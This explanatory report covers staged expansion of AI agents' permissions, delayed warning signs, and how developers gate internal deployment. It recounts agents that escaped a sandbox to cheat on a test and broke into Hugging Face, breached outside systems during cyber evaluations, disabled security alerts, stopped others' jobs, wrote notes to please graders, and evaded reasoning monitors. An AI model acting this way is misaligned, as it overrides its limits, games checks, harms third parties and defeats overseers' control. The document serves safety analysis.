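# Expanding an AI system's permissions in stages when warning signs arrive late and causes are hard to separate

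## What does it mean to expand an AI system's permissions in stages?

An organisation that expands an AI system's permissions in stages starts the system with few powers, watches how it behaves, and adds powers one step at a time. Organisations use this method mostly for AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A person decides whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent with access to a company's servers can carry out a bad plan itself. Its access, and whether anyone checks its actions beforehand, therefore matter at least as much as its capability.

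Governments recommend the method too. In May the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), together with the National Security Agency and agencies of four allied countries, published guidance on adopting AI agents. The agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before expanding an agent's autonomy, TechInformed reported.

### A coding agent and four permissions

Suppose a company has a coding agent that does 2,000 tasks a day. (The company is invented.) A task might be a bug to fix, a test to write or an old library to update. At the start the agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on code that the company has already published, and an engineer reads every change before anyone uses it. The company is considering four permissions:

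- read private code and data;
- read web pages and outside messages;
- send data outside the company;
- merge and deploy code without human approval, which means putting changes into the shared code base and then into the running product.

Each of these has an ordinary business reason. The agent needs to see private code to fix it, and much of the documentation it needs is on the web. Some tasks involve an outside testing service or a supplier's bug tracker. If a person had to approve every task, reviewing 2,000 tasks at ten minutes each would take more than forty engineers a full working day.

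A *permission* is something an AI system is technically able and allowed to do. A *control* is a restriction or check on the system, such as the sandbox, the engineer's review or a spending limit. Relaxing a control expands permissions. The last item on the list is an example, because the company would remove a human check without giving the system access to any new data.

A *stage* is a period in which the agent runs under one fixed set of permissions and controls. If someone switches on web access for an afternoon, that afternoon is a separate stage, even if nobody planned it. A *gate* is the decision between stages about whether to move on, which people make using criteria they wrote down beforehand. The *waiting period*, which engineers also call a soak period, is the minimum time or number of tasks between one expansion and the next. For the coding agent, fourteen days and 28,000 tasks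 are equivalent if the workload is steady. They differ over a holiday, when the days pass but the agent does hardly any work that could reveal a fault.

Real products, such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex, have settings that correspond to most of this. According to *Sandbox*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, the sandbox limits what the agent can technically reach, and a separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files. In "workspace-write" mode, it can also edit the project's files and run routine commands there. Full access removes all file and network limits. The approval policy ranges from asking before any command outside a trusted set to never asking.

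The two settings vary independently. OpenAI's companion page, *Agent approvals & security*, lists one combination in which Codex can only read files and never asks for approval. In another, the usual default, Codex can edit project files without approval but needs approval to use the network.

The companion page also shows how a company can divide a permission into smaller ones. Codex can search the web through a stored index that OpenAI maintains, without opening a live connection. The documentation still tells users to treat the results as untrusted, since a web page may contain instructions that the agent then follows. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. A company could therefore grant permission to "send data outside the company" over several stages.

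### Who may use it, what it may do, how closely people check

People use the word "staged" for three different things, and a plan that is cautious about one of them may be careless about another.

The oldest use of staged expansion concerns who gets the model. Between February and November 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, which writes paragraphs of text, in four sizes from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It held back the larger versions at first because of concerns about fake news, impersonation and spam. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the nine months gave OpenAI time to analyse risks as the models grew and gave everyone else time to adapt.

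The term has since widened, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as release in steps over a set time, with the intervals meant for monitoring and research on harms. In its example of a failed stage, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the model's weights, the files needed to run it, leaked twelve days later. For models that stay on the developer's servers, staging usually means giving access to a narrow group first. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists this as a possible safety measure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

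A model's permissions can expand without any change in who uses it. For example, a coding agent could serve the same engineers throughout, seeing only published code at first and later gaining access to the customer database.

How closely people check a system is separate from what the system can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes the two as autonomy and agency. In the paper's example, an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching, and whose only tool is a calculator, has a lot of autonomy but little agency, because it can do almost nothing. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback is the reverse.

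Checking can also loosen without anyone passing a gate. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users approve each action by default. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervised the agent rather than an end to supervision. That seems plausible, though people who stay with a product for 750 sessions may have been more trusting to begin with. Either way, thousands of users relaxed a control by habit, without written criteria. The same can happen inside a company that believes it is still in its first stage.

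In practice the three get mixed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a model moving from sandboxed research to closely monitored internal deployment and then to external deployment. Each move changes both who uses the model and its safeguards.

### Why capability and permission are different quantities

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a better model need not be given more freedom. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. To support their argument, they describe five ways of building one agent, varying only its autonomy. The model, tools and computer stay the same, and so does the request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

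At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and does most of it while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. As a *collaborator*, the user splits a shared plan with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. A *consultant* comments on the agent's plan and drafts but no longer works alongside it. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At the highest level, the user is an *observer*, who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

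A strong model can operate at any of the five levels, and a weak one can run unattended if its job is small enough. But the scale measures only the user's role. The user is an observer of both the unattended calculator and an unattended agent with access to a production system, yet the two aren't equally risky. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil similarly object that the scheme has no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or for weighing the consequences of the level it gets. Their alternative uses one scale for capability and another for what they call the allowed autonomy level.

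| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Allowed autonomy: what the organisation lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result on request | Run one bounded task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help a person decide | Give advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and finish a task that a person has defined | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo steps or some other mitigation |
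| 4 | Turn an open-ended goal into steps and carry them out | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single actions |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | Make and execute decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which limits how much autonomy it can be allowed. A system with level 3 capability can have level 3 autonomy at most. Reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering what the system could affect, whether people could reverse its actions and who would be accountable for them. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level of autonomy. If the application is too risky even at level 1, they send it back for redesign.

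Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs one level below the ceiling set by their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It has level 4 capability, but a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the same source, so a person supervises it and approves the consequential steps (level 3). The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at level 3, but the company restricts it to advice because its conclusions are hard to check and nobody can take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. These are a company's descriptions of its own scheme, with no comparison group. They show that reviewers can use the two scales on real systems, but two cases cannot show whether the scheme prevents accidents.

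Under this scheme an organisation can expand a system's permissions in stages without reassessing its capability. It can run the system at level 2, improve its means of undoing mistakes, move up to level 3, and go back down if conditions change. This depends on the system staying the same, but many permissions change the system. In the drilling-data case each component has level 3 capability by itself, but the assembled system reaches level 4. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, and that would lapse when the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment. Web access lets the coding agent do things it could not do before, even if nobody has changed the model. So although capability and permission are different quantities, a company cannot measure capability once and then adjust only permissions.

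Sources disagree, or at least differ in emphasis, about how to interpret a gap between the autonomy a model can handle and the autonomy it is given. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for its finding that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them in early 2026. The term makes the gap sound like something to use up. Zheng and colleagues treat the gap as a deliberate choice. Both can be right about the same agent, since a measurement of what a model can accomplish is weak evidence of how often it will do something unwanted along the way or how much harm that would do.

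### The case for stages, and two assumptions

The simplest argument for stages is that they limit damage. While the coding agent works in its sandbox, an engineer can discard a bad change, and an agent with no route out of the company has a hard time leaking anything. The other argument is that people learn things from real use that they don't learn from testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks, which a small group inside the company used under monitoring. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards from the failures, and then restored limited access. This is the developer's own account, but it is a fair example of the method working, because few people had access, someone was watching, and there was still time to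 stop.

Staying at the first stage forever is not a safe alternative. Apart from the forty engineers, another problem is approval fatigue. People who must confirm every harmless step stop reading what they confirm, so the control can become less effective while it is formally still in place. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the open problems of approval.

The method assumes that problems appear before the next step and that people can trace a problem to the step that caused it.

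Suppose the company grants its four permissions in the order of the list, two weeks apart, starting on day 0. The agent can send data out from day 28 and deploy code by itself from day 42. On day 50, a customer finds some of the company's private data on a public website. If the data left through the agent's outgoing connection, it may have done so in any of about 44,000 tasks. If it left before day 42, the people who approved the last permission did so after the harm had occurred, having seen two weeks of apparently clean operation. Warning signs often lag behind events, so a period without them is weak evidence of safety when nobody knows how long the lag is. OpenAI faced a similar difficulty in 2019. When it released the largest GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse but added that it could not be aware of all threats.

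The cause is also hard to trace. The agent may have sent the data because a web page instructed it to. The leak would then have required private data, outside text and an outgoing connection together, so the permission to send data, though the most obvious cause, would not have caused it alone. Four permissions make sixteen possible sets, counting the empty one. A company that grants them one at a time, in one order, runs its agent under only five, so it may never see how the agent behaves with outside text and an outgoing connection but no private data. The company may also have updated the model on day 35, which would add another possible cause.

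## How do AI developers stage access to their own models?

Before any customer gets a new AI model, its developer trains and tests it, and then staff give it real work, sometimes with access to the developer's own code and servers. The developer therefore faces the same decisions as the company with the coding agent, but about a model that nobody has used before.

### Research, internal deployment, external deployment

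Under OpenAI's November 2026 procedure, a model starts with research in sandboxes, then moves to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work outside the sandboxes, and then to external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and the safeguards before each move.

OpenAI combines four layers of protection so that if one fails, another may still prevent or limit the harm. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Sandboxes and other security measures limit the files, tools and networks it can reach. Classifiers are programs that block dangerous requests and actions. Monitoring checks for abnormal behaviour so that people can intervene. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account from 日本時事新聞, details how the balance between the layers changes from stage to stage.

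| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed computers with no live internet connection | Containment and monitoring | An approved safety case for jobs that run agents |
| Internal deployment | The internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can catch misbehaviour; safety review |
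| External deployment | Many more users, tasks and computing environments | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse | More tests, with outside testers for the most capable models; safety review |

Developers have reason to contain a model most tightly when no customer is involved. A model in training has not yet had all its safety training or passed the reviews for release, and it takes huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. Research can also involve larger groups of agents than the public ever uses. OpenAI gives the example of a group of 10,000 agents that it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

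OpenAI surrounds research models with three barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network barrier cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. OpenAI continually has teams of its strongest models try to break through these barriers so that staff can find the weak points.

In November OpenAI also announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job that runs agents needs an approved safety case, a structured argument that its risks are acceptable. Each time the job requests output from a model, the system checks that the job is still authorised. After a decision to stop a job, its output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output.

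OpenAI cannot yet produce quite what the term "safety case" implies. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, treats safety cases as a goal and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a configuration error gave an agent in training limited internet access, and it sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Under rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within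 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert was in that class, staff took about five times as long as the rules allow. A faster switch would have saved little of that time. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

For the coding agent, the move to internal deployment adds users and also gives the model private code and data, outside text and a way to send data out, all at one gate. The model's actions can also directly affect the systems that OpenAI uses to develop and run its products. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk.

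Before the move, staff test the model's alignment and its *monitorability*, or how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex to see how the new model would have behaved. Staff also install the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. Employees who use Codex must generally run it with Auto-Review, which assesses risky-looking actions and refers them back to the user. OpenAI monitors everything frontier models do at this stage, paying special attention to data leaving the company.

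That makes monitoring a main protection just when the model has gained broad access. Monitoring may also be getting harder. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, evaded monitors of its reasoning better than its predecessor in some tests. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had already found flaws in the monitoring system OpenAI used in July.

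Internal deployment is also a test for the next stage. Employees see how the model behaves in real work. Before release, OpenAI looks again at the alerts from that period, runs more safety evaluations, attacks the model with automated tools and publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. After release, staff and AI agents search for misuse across accounts, which can reveal patterns that no single conversation would show.

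OpenAI's final review can stop a model's release, and did so at least once this year. In late September, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its scope and authorisation, or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its successor came out nearly two months later. OpenAI conducts this review itself, although it also bears the losses when a model fails. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, "may" review the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

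### The Hugging Face incident

Much of this procedure is only a few months old. OpenAI tightened it after its models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet. But they could install software packages through a shared internal service, which had internet access so that it could download them. The agents used this service to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet.

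The agents were mostly trying to cheat. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents that could not solve a problem looked for its solution elsewhere, including at Hugging Face. They obtained some private data there and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

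The agents got out of the sandbox and into the rest of the network through previously unknown flaws in the package service, even though OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. Nobody had decided to give them internet access, but the decision to let them run code and use a shared service that was online still granted them permissions, even though the work was called testing.

The people running the test had also relaxed controls, leaving them weaker than at the stage that was supposed to follow. Customers' versions of the models run with standing instructions, classifiers and automatic review of risky actions, none of which applied in this test. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. Before July, OpenAI had also monitored the reasoning of most of its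 internal coding agents, but not during these evaluations.

Developers have good reason to test a model without its safeguards, because they learn little about how well it can carry out attacks if it refuses to try. But such a capability test combines a strong model with weak controls, which a cautious developer would leave until last, so it is not necessarily the safest stage even if it is called the first.

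OpenAI also passed a gate during the incident, though it may not have thought of it as one. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the package service. The security team rebuilt it and the evaluations resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board. By 8 July agents had found a new route to the internet, and on 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July.

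Restarting the evaluations restored permissions after the problem appeared to be fixed. The decision to restart required the same information as any other decision to expand access, and another team had some of it.

OpenAI then changed several parts of its staging:

- It paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and restored the jobs one by one after checking each.
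- It halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August its largest planned run was still on hold.
- It extended monitoring to all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.
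- It cut frontier training off from the live internet.

OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model and closed it to researchers, according to the company's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026).

To check the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because OpenAI had already studied that behaviour closely. The September case, which monitoring caught quickly, is better evidence because nobody had seen it in advance.

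The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Anthropic has since suspended some of the tests in which models had internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report on unreleased models.

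### One model on different terms

Developers can also give different customers different levels of access at the same stage. Anthropic released one model in two configurations: Fable, for general use, and Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, for partners it trusts. Both have the same underlying capability, which shows that a company can set permissions and controls separately from capability.

Mythos goes to fewer people than Fable but with fewer safeguards, so neither configuration is simply the more cautious one. Because the users and safeguards differ, a month without incidents in one configuration is weak evidence about the other. Anthropic chose the Mythos partners because it trusted them, so their record is of little use in predicting what a malicious customer would do. Fable's record shows how the model behaves with its safeguards on, and when a safeguard blocks an attempt, Anthropic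 may never learn how much harm the attempt would have caused.

OpenAI similarly offers vetted experts stronger cyber-defence capabilities through a programme called Daybreak, and vetted researchers a life-sciences model called Rosalind. It counts both arrangements as protections because they keep the strongest capabilities away from most potential attackers.

In June 2026, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected. Three months later, OpenAI itself chose to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, so it does not oppose all delays.

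A staggered release slows outsiders' access to a model but does not restrict how the developer uses it. The month after its staggered release, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, running with reduced safeguards in OpenAI's own tests. The agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Choosing the first customers more carefully would not have prevented this.

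### What the published frameworks require

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. These frameworks mostly tie safeguards to what a model can do, and contain less about what the company connects the model to.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. When a model reaches High in a dangerous area, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group then makes recommendations, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects.

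The July incident exposed a gap between those thresholds. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September). No OpenAI model had that designation when agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the cybersecurity rule for development had not yet taken effect. But the agents could already do serious harm with the access they had. OpenAI has since said it will revise the framework to bring together safeguards in training and deployment.

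Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. It extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research, because such models can do their most consequential work inside the company.

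Anthropic says its risk management begins in training and also covers internal use, according to Exame. In one case, it held a 24-hour review of an early model, Mythos Preview, before its staff could use it widely.

State laws in the US also mention internal use, but they let developers decide the specifics. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The California and New York laws use nearly identical wording on internal use.

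| Framework or law | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards during development if the model reaches Critical | Safeguards before deployment if the model reaches High |
| OpenAI's three-stage procedure | Alignment and monitorability tests, then a safety review | Further tests and a safety review |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Safety case review before large-scale use, for models that could greatly speed up AI research | Safety case review for models at a critical level |
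| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A published approach to catastrophic risk, and a review of safeguards before extensive use | A review of safeguards before deployment |

None of OpenAI's framework, its three-stage procedure, or Google DeepMind's framework requires the company to relax permissions one at a time or sets a minimum wait between stages. OpenAI restored research jobs individually in August, but a single job may have several permissions. The nearest thing to a fixed wait is Anthropic's experimental rule that it will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days.

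Granting permissions separately matters most when a model moves to internal deployment. If it gains access to source code, Slack and the internet on the same day and company data later appears outside the company, developers can't tell from the timing which permission was responsible. Codex already has separate settings for files, approvals and the network, so OpenAI could grant at least some of these permissions separately. Developers would probably reply that a model without network access or internal documents can't do the work on which they want to judge it, which is true for some tasks.

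### Does internal deployment need its own gate?

Internal use of a model can harm people who never agreed to take part, which is an argument against a developer concentrating its checks on the day customers get access. In Transformer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face incident to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers.

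Employees may also have access to versions without the usual safeguards, which would be more useful to a malicious insider or a thief. Internal models also increasingly help to build and monitor their successors. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. A model in that role could hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards a dead end, and this would be hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Such sabotage remains mostly hypothetical, unlike the break-in, but a check at release would come too late to prevent either.

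Developers now largely accept that a model used only internally can still pose risks. According to Exame, Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk. OpenAI tests models before staff can use them outside the sandbox, and earlier this year it temporarily withdrew a model from internal use.

They also argue that internal use produces evidence that tests cannot. In one case, an agent disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to the alerts. A test for this would have been hard to think of in advance. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December, describes the limits of such evidence. Internal use reflects the habits of the company's own researchers, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. Safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. These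 limits are a reason not to rely on internal use as the main test for release, but it is still needed.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should check developers' decisions to expand access. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the solution is careful measurement and monitoring, an engineering mentality and transparency. Critics reply that outsiders can see very little. The section on internal deployment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less than a page long. California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, by default every three months, but the reports are private and the law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices in them. One expert quoted in Transformer said that even the Hugging Face incident would seemingly not have been reportable under any of the three state laws.

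In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, whose first assessments cover models during training and internal use, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect its findings, which gives readers more than a company's own account would. OpenAI still decides whether a model may move to the next stage, which is a greater power than publishing a report.

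## Why do warning signs arrive after permissions have been widened?

Several things must happen before the people who widened an AI system's permissions learn that they made a mistake. The system has to encounter a situation in which it misbehaves, the harm has to become visible, someone has to report it, and someone has to recognise that the report is more than noise. *Signal lag* is the time from a harmful event until the decision-makers know of it. The wait for a situation that triggers the misbehaviour comes before signal lag and also delays the warning.

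### Where the time goes

An agent may behave well for months because its work has not yet involved the conditions under which it would misbehave. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model to test whether its own audit would find the problem, and the audit missed it. The model misbehaved only under conditions that were plausible but did not come up in the work Anthropic's staff were then doing. Granting a permission often means adding a tool, and Anthropic noted that a new tool could have created those conditions.

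Ordinary breakdowns can be triggers too. Claude Mythos Preview is a model so good at hacking that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it tried to get round restrictions most often when it lacked access it needed for a task, or when a bug or outage stopped it from finishing. Two weeks in which nothing breaks would reveal little of this behavior.

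The next delay is between the harmful event and the harm becoming visible, and it can be very long if nobody keeps records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in such records on the platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models and rate them. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use switched off both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. About 50,000 people had access.

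Anthropic later used a model to scan every message people had sent in those eleven months. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that did not come from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap seems to have done little harm, but nobody could have known that while it lasted. Anthropic had published a risk rating of "very low" in February and has since corrected it to "low".

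Even visible harm can go unreported. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic did not find them until 24 July, one day after it began searching 141,006 test runs. It searched only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The public registry's security system removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic did not learn of it until July.

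In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar objected that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught these incidents. That seems fair. The search took a day, so nobody was looking for nearly all of the three-month lag. According to rud.is (2026), a blog that analysed Anthropic's August risk report, the company's monitoring sampled only 0.2% of the category of activity that included the incidents. If it picked runs at random, it had just over a 1% chance of picking at least one of the six runs involved.

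The quick search was also incomplete. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in test runs it had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The January incident had already happened when Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as very low in February, and again in April. Anthropic has since raised that rating to low, and attributes the change to the uncertainty the incidents created.

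The last delay is the time people need to tell a true report from a false alarm. In April, one of the main monitors on Anthropic's internal agents flagged about 1% of the traffic it checked. A second stage discarded 95% of those flags, and researchers read around 50 records a week. When Anthropic planted five records of simulated attacks in a day's traffic, four reached the researchers. The monitor also flagged two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had mass-deleted jobs on a computing cluster, but neither reached the researchers. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

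Suppose the coding agent from the first section causes one harmful event in 10,000 tasks. At 2,000 tasks a day, that is one event every five days. A monitor that flags 1% of tasks produces about 100 flags in the same five days, and at most one or two of them point to a harmful event. Discarding 95 flags leaves few enough to read, but a flag for a harmful event may be among those discarded.

People, like filters, can dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that reviewers sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use for longer. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgement and did not stop the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

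### Leading and lagging indicators

A *leading indicator*, such as a blocked call, unusual tool use or an attempt to gain more access, tends to appear before serious harm. A *lagging indicator*, such as an incident report or an audit finding, records harm that has already happened. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent safety, similarly distinguishes process metrics from outcome metrics. Process metrics include how often an agent breaks a constraint and how much of its activity the logs cover. The survey recommends using both in release decisions.

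Early warning signs sometimes give people enough time to act. In February, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. This suggested that the model was learning to please whoever graded it. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

Other early signs are harder to interpret. Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of its training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic found this worrying, but did not know whether anything similar would happen in real work.

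Leading indicators mostly record an agent encountering a control, so they miss harm where no control is in the way. When a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation, it stopped everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. It had the access to do this, so there was no blocked call to count. Similarly, in the cybersecurity tests, Claude reached the internet through a connection that someone had left open by mistake.

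Relaxing a control can also remove the indicator that depended on it. While engineers review the coding agent's changes, the share they reject is a useful early warning sign. Once the agent can merge code without approval, nobody rejects anything, so the rejection rate drops to zero, which would look like an improvement on a chart.

Lagging indicators are better evidence of real damage, but they leave out near misses and harm that the victims have not noticed or cannot connect to the agent. They are especially weak when few people use the system. Outside organisations that tried Mythos Preview on a small scale reported no serious incidents of misalignment, while Anthropic observed a few dozen significant ones in its own use. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed in more than size, but the lack of serious reports from the outside organisations was clearly poor evidence that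 the model was safe.

Neither kind of indicator works on activity that nobody records. rud.is describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company didn't log or cover with its automated after-the-fact monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. This is a reason to measure log coverage before counting alerts, because unlogged work produces no alerts whether or not something went wrong.

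### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much in training that Anthropic added a 24-hour restriction in February 2026 to find out whether the model might act against Anthropic from inside the company's systems. During that time, only a small test group could use the first deployable version, and nobody could run it in internal agent tools such as Claude Code.

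Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel:

- An automated auditor put the model through simulated situations, including a variant in which researchers suppressed its awareness that it might be in a test.
- Staff replayed a week of real requests to internal coding agents, to see what the new model would have done with them.
- Security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.
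- Other tests measured how well it could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much reasoning it could do without writing it down.
- Researchers also reviewed its recent behaviour in training.

The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before they lifted the block.

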